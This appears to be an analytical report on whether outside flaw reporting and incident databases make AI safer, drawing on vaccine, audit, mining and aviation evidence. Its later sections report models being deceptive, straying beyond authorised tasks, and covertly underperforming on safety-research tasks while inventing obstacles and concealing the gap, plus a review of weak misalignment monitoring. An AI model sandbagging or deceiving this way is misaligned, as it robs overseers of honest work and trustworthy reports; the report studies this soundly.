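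The betting test worked well with β at 1.2. The first group it flagged suffered, on average, 1.70 times the average rate of harm in the first version and 1.65 times in the second. A quicker but less rigorous test did much worse when β was 1.6 and people with poor finances reported most. The first group it flagged suffered only 1.05 times the average rate, so an administrator who acted on the result would have raised a nearly groundless alarm.

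### The comparison with vaccines

Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the model for this kind of monitoring. Patients can report any suspected side effect, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some. The agencies look for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate them.

VAERS helped show that Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men. Doctors published the first cases in early 2021, and later analyses of pooled reports identified who was most affected. Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

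This result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the method works, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In practice, they would have had to learn this from the doctors' case reports first. Young men are also more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine, so the flag alone would not have proved that the vaccine was responsible.

AI systems are harder to monitor this way. Health agencies know roughly how many people of each age and sex have received a vaccine, which gives the test its baseline. Usually only the developer knows how many people use a chatbot, and even the developer may not know their age or sex. A vaccine also stays the same from one dose to the next, whereas a developer can change a model overnight, so a database administrator might unknowingly pool complaints about two different versions.

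Another advantage of VAERS is that it can require some professionals to report. Reporting is still incomplete, but it depends less on people who choose to complain. A doctor who sees a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice has no comparable duty to report it.

A single hospital's AI scribe comes closer to the vaccine case. The hospital knows how many consultations the scribe recorded in each department, can ask the vendor to announce updates, and could require staff to report certain errors. A public database about all chatbots would have none of these advantages.

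### Who uses the databases

The AI Incident Database was meant to do for AI what accident records do for aviation. Its stated purpose is to help researchers and developers "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes", and its intended users include product managers, risk officers and engineers.

The AI Incident Database also invites researchers to explore its entries, and their use of it is the best documented. Li and colleagues analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI, and other groups have used entries to classify software bugs or privacy risks. One university used the database in a machine learning course and found that students came to see AI harms as more urgent. The OECD built its monitor mainly to give policymakers evidence.

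Insurers also want to use incident records because they need to know how often AI systems cause losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shared industry database that would combine public incidents with insurers' private data on their customers.

Engineers have less to gain from the existing entries. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. They cite one good exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk from the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. But that study could use official investigations, which don't exist for most AI incidents.

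In 2023, the AI Incident Database began trying to fill the gap by recording companies' public responses to incidents. Only 48 of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined had a response, and 5.8% of new incidents have had one since the effort began. A response may also not help other developers. In one that the database presents as an example, Facebook described how a group had used its services to manipulate people and what Facebook had done in response, but not how it would prevent a recurrence.

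None of these studies traces a product change to a database entry. Allmendinger and colleagues list several changes that followed incidents, and attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. For example, the driverless car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot.

The lack of changes traceable to incident databases is unsurprising, because an entry usually appears after the news story, when the company involved already knows about the failure. An entry is more likely to help a different developer, whose engineers might read about the failure and test for it before launch. They would have little reason to announce this, and the databases don't record incidents that were prevented. The lack of traceable changes is therefore weak evidence that the databases have no effect, but there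 is also no good evidence that they have one.

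## Whether organised outside discovery makes AI safer

To find out whether organised outside discovery makes AI safer, a researcher would compare two versions of the same developer. One relies on internal evaluation alone. The other adds to that evaluation a known place for outsiders to send reports, staff to triage them, and some protection from bans and lawsuits for the people who report. The second version is better if it finds more flaws, fixes them sooner and, above all, leads to less harm.

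A developer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, for example by collecting hundreds of reports and repairing nothing. For a single flaw,

harm avoided = h × d × f

where h is the number of people the flaw harms each week, d is how many weeks earlier the developer repairs it because of an outside report, and f is the share of the harm that the repair prevents. Suppose an AI scribe's missing dosing schedules harm four patients a week. A nurse's report brings the repair forward by ten weeks, and the repair works three-quarters of the time. The report has then spared 30 patients. If the vendor was about to find the flaw anyway, d is zero and the report has added nothing, however good it was.

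No developer relies on internal evaluation alone, because users complain whether or not anyone has organised a channel for them. A study of whether organised reporting makes AI safer would therefore have to compare it with the emails and social media posts that developers already get.

### Estimating how many flaws outsiders add

Comparing the insiders' list of flaws with the outsiders' list gives an estimate of how many flaws a system has in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They net some, mark them, put them back and net again. If few fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake must hold many more than were marked. Likewise, if few of the flaws outsiders find are on the insiders' list, the system must have many more than the insiders found.

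Let insiders find a flaws and outsiders find b, with m flaws on both lists, and let N be the unknown total. If outsiders are as likely to find a flaw that insiders found as one that insiders missed, then the share of insiders' flaws that outsiders also found should roughly match the share of all flaws that outsiders found:

m/a ≈ b/N, so N ≈ ab/m

If insiders find 80 flaws, outsiders find 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 50/20 = 200. The two lists contain 110 different flaws, so about 90 remain unfound. Outsiders found 30 flaws that insiders had missed, which raised the share found from 40% to 55%. Because the overlap is only 20, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 250.

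The estimate fails when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both groups find the same easy ones. This table shows an invented system with 350 flaws that produces the same three counts.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws in the system | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Found by insiders | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by outsiders | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Found by both | 16 | 4 | 20 |
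| Found by neither | 6 | 234 | 240 |

The overlap among easy flaws makes the search look more thorough than it was. The developer would think 90 flaws remained when there were 240, nearly all of them hard to find. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard flaws would give the right totals, but people usually can't tell how hard a flaw is to find until they have found it.

The estimate can also be too high. If insiders mostly test for help with weapons and outsiders mostly report bad medical advice, the lists will barely overlap, however many flaws there are in total. With an overlap of 5 instead of 20, the estimate rises to 800. Staff also have to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, and each decision changes m.

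The overlap is more useful for deciding how to spend money. Suppose the developer could hire a second internal team for the cost of running a reporting channel. The new team also finds 50 flaws, but 40 are already on the internal list because the team has the same training and habits as the first. It adds 10 flaws, whereas the outsiders added 30. Only the developer can make this comparison, because it requires the internal list.

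A fair comparison would also count the outsiders' time. If their 50 flaws came from 400 reports that took an hour each to write, the 30 new flaws each took about 13 hours of skilled work, on top of the developer's triage. Most clinicians and lawyers who send such reports are unpaid, and it is reasonable to object that they are working for free for very rich companies. That is a reason to pay them rather than do without their reports. Bug bounties show that paying for each report can attract a large number of bad ones. A vendor could instead pay a hospital for a few hours of a pharmacist's time each week, whether or not she finds anything.

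### Facial analysis after a public audit

The closest thing to direct evidence about AI is several years old. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without naming any company in the paper, and published the names in February 2018.

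Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (percentage points) | Gap, 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
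| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. IBM took 66 days, and the other two took just over six months. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first audit, and in 2018 their software misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

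This was not a controlled experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They added Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, which makes it a poor example of a company untouched by that audit. With only five companies, one unusual firm could also change the result.

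The audit probably sped up the repairs, though the study can't show by how much. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, and the improvements were largest where it had found the most errors. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because a company may already be working on changes when criticism appears. Epic, for example, had started work on its second sepsis model before the University of Michigan's critical study came out.

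The follow-up also shows why outsiders should check a company's fix themselves. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found about 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

A company may fix the example that embarrassed it without fixing the cause, as Google seemed to do at first when it removed AI Overviews for two searches that the Guardian had named. The facial analysis companies did more, since their systems improved on the audit's photographs even though the companies never received them. But the audit covered only one task. In 2019, the US government tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and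 African American faces as for white ones.

A narrow repair means a low f in the formula for harm avoided. Outsiders can estimate f by holding back some of their examples and testing the repaired system on those. If a chatbot now gives the right dose for the three drugs in a pharmacist's report but still gets ten similar drugs wrong, the company has fixed the reported examples without fixing the cause. A repair can also create a new problem. IBM built a collection of Flickr photographs to make its software work better on a wider range of faces, but Flickr's users had never agreed to have their photographs used for facial recognition.

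### How publicity affects software repairs

In software security, Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that publicly disclosing a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. They used observational data and did not randomly choose which vulnerabilities to disclose.

The vulnerabilities that people publicise may differ from those they keep private. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data that researchers had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities went unfixed for longer than private ones. According to the post, this was because people tended to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately, and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, its author concluded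 that fixes took about 35% longer when the vulnerability stayed private.

The post's results seem to contradict that conclusion. It used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, and the results for private disclosure average out to a positive number. In this kind of model, a positive number normally means faster fixes, so unless the data used the opposite labels, vendors seem to have fixed privately disclosed vulnerabilities sooner. The model also accounted for little of the variation in repair times, so it is weak evidence either way.

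The original estimate is still the better guide, and it suggests that the threat of publication gives vendors a reason to hurry. But these studies are more than 20 years old and covered only vulnerabilities that had already been found, so they didn't measure whether outsiders find more. An AI developer under the same pressure might only add a filter that catches the published example.

### Safety disclosure in US mines

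The evidence from mining is stronger because it includes injury data and a comparison group. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, publicly traded US companies that own mines have had to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when inspectors find an imminent danger. Privately held mining companies, which don't have to do either, are the comparison group.

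Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure rule with privately held mines. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, disclosure led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. But productivity fell by 0.9% relative to the privately held mines.

The safety information in the financial reports was already on the website of the government's mine safety agency, but investors either didn't know about it or found it hard to use. When a company also reported an imminent danger in a financial filing, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the information appeared only on the agency's website. The effect on injuries therefore seems to have come from showing known failures to people who could penalise the company for them.

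The mining study gives some support to the idea that AI companies should publish confirmed failures, but little to collecting reports that nobody with power will read. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that disclosure can reduce risk, and add that accountability depends on whether the people who receive the information can impose consequences. A hospital that buys AI software can cancel its contract, but someone who uses a free chatbot has much less influence.

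AI also lacks some of the conditions that made disclosure work in mining. Mines have government inspectors and a legal duty to record injuries, so investors saw counts of real events. No one counts the injuries that a chatbot's advice contributes to. When companies have to describe risks in general terms, the information can become less useful. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to give the warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

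### Confidential reporting in aviation and on the railways

Aviation is the model most often proposed for AI, partly because of how its reporting system began. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

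The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts who know the relevant part of aviation remove anything that could identify the reporter and then alert the organisations that could fix the problem. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system and gives reporters limited immunity from penalties.

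NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts in total. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The paper credits the system with contributing to important changes, such as the rule that pilots avoid unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, but says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The system's long life is evidence that people in aviation value it, but doesn't show how much safer it made flying, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same 50 years.

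The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a railway scheme based on the aviation one, does have figures on outcomes. Railway workers report near misses to an outside body, now NASA, which removes their names. A railway team of workers, managers and government inspectors then looks for causes and recommends changes. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed four sites for five years each. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites, injuries fell at one, and workers' views of the safety culture improved at all four.

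These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The evaluators did not assign railways to the scheme at random, and at least one of the declines was not statistically significant. They also chose suitable measures of safety for each site after looking at several kinds of data, and with enough measures to choose from, some will improve by chance.

A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious. It had accident rates for railways inside and outside the scheme. The participating railways sometimes had lower rates, but not consistently over time, and the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations, such as separate safety programmes.

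They also found that few railways tracked what happened after a report. Of 232 recorded changes, the largest group (43.5%) were administrative or organisational, and only 15.5% were engineering changes. The most common single response was a written notice. A notice can help only if people read and remember it, whereas a change to the equipment works even when they are tired.

Metro-North, a commuter railway in the New York area, was the exception. It put one manager in charge of the scheme, interviewed workers about incidents when their reports lacked detail, and let all employees see the data. People stop reporting when they see no result. Pierobon (2026) says in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting in aviation likewise depends on people believing it will bring a meaningful response.

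### What carries over to AI

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether an AI disclosure programme, including the FLARE-AI reporting form, helps people find more flaws, fix them faster or reduce harm. Longpre and colleagues argue that outside experts and users bring more varied knowledge, new methods, independence and greater speed. These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it is.

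Hospitals could copy much of the aviation and railway model. Their staff use the same AI tools every day, know what a correct output looks like, and may hesitate to report an error they nearly acted on. A neutral body could remove names from the reports and look for the same error at several hospitals, which would prevent a repeat of the situation before the Dulles crash, when one airline knew about the danger and the others did not. The railway evidence also suggests that hospitals should record what the vendor changed and check whether the change worked.

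A reporting system like NASA's for aviation would be harder to run for members of the public who use chatbots. A pilot knows when an aircraft has come too close to a mountain, but a chatbot user may never learn that an answer was wrong. The FAA can also order every airline to change a procedure, while no regulator has comparable day-to-day authority over the answers chatbots give. Alerting the right organisation, as NASA does, would therefore often mean alerting a developer that is free to ignore the warning.

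A developer could run a fairly simple trial to test whether a reporting channel helps. Suppose its medical chatbot covers 40 specialties. The developer could randomly choose 20, invite specialists in those fields to report errors, and assign staff to deal with the reports. Doctors who don't know which specialties were chosen would mark a fresh sample of answers from all 40 before the trial and six months later. If the error rate fell from 5% to 3% in the chosen specialties and from 5% to 4% in the others, the channel would have prevented about one error per 100 answers. Some repairs would probably improve the other specialties too, so the trial might underestimate the benefit.

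The developer would also need a third group of specialties, where it spent the same money on more internal testing. Without that group, the trial would show only that extra effort helps.

### What internal evaluation can do that outsiders can't

Outside discovery usually begins after release, when people may already have come to harm. Internal evaluation can stop a flawed system from reaching anyone. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

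No public reporting channel could have done this, because the public never had the model. The case also suggests that OpenAI had come to give its internal tests more weight since April 2025, when it released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its own testers' unease. OpenAI hasn't said that users' complaints about that update contributed to the later decision, but if they did, some of the benefit of outside discovery now looks like a benefit of internal evaluation.

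One shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, isn't enough to tell how often internal tests succeed. A cancelled release makes the news, but outsiders can't count the flawed models that pass. Nobody can say how much harm Astra would have done, either.

Outside experts can report a hazard before it harms anyone. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it, for example, may protect the next patient by reporting it. A report made after someone has been hurt can still prevent similar cases. This reasoning fails for failures where even one case would be unacceptable, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous virus. Testing for those risks has to happen before the model is released, and outsiders can help only if the developer gives them access by then.

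Insiders can also run experiments that need access to a model's training. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version, and didn't say that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

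This would have been very hard for a single user to find, because one poor piece of code looks like an ordinary failure and the pattern appears only when someone compares many matched tasks. Outside researchers could have made that comparison if they had thought of it. But they couldn't have found, as OpenAI did, that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

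Still, the discovery began much as outside discoveries do, with people who knew the work noticing something odd while using the model. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it. Internal evaluation benefits from the same kind of expert attention that clinicians and lawyers bring, but OpenAI's staff are mainly experts in AI.

If outsiders became good at finding flaws, developers might test less themselves and treat the public as free testers. They have a commercial reason to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and a competitor could get ahead by leaving more testing to users. No one seems to have measured whether reporting channels have this effect.

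One safeguard would be to treat certain outside reports as failures of internal testing. When a user reports a serious flaw, the developer could ask whether a reasonable test would have caught it before release. If so, the developer could add that test and publish how often this happens. A developer that relied too heavily on the public to find flaws would then have a visibly bad record. Dai and colleagues, who want developers and others to pool individual reports, likewise say that pooling would add to existing forms of evaluation but cannot replace them.

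### Outside reviewers with inside access

Some reviewers work between these two positions. The developer shows them confidential evidence, and they reach and publish their own conclusions. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2026 with its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment was low.

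METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

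METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, but its access to unpublished material still made its review useful. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own staff had seen these examples and still presented a more favourable picture.

The same confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking whether METR read the withheld examples correctly. The developer also usually decides what reviewers see and whether to invite them back, which may discourage harsh criticism. METR's blunt wording suggests that this didn't stop it here, but a legal right to see the evidence would be safer than relying on a company's goodwill.

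Reviews like METR's can't replace reports from people who use AI at work. A small team looking for signs of catastrophic risk is unlikely to notice that an AI medical scribe leaves out dosing schedules or that a chatbot misreads a contract. It would need a specialist in every field where people use the model.

However, reviewers with access could help determine how much those other outsiders contribute. A developer may not want to publish its list of known flaws, because some would help attackers. It could instead show the list to a reviewer, who would compare it with outside reports and publish only three numbers: how many flaws insiders found, how many outsiders found, and how many both found. The reviewer could also separate serious flaws from trivial ones and check how long each took to repair.
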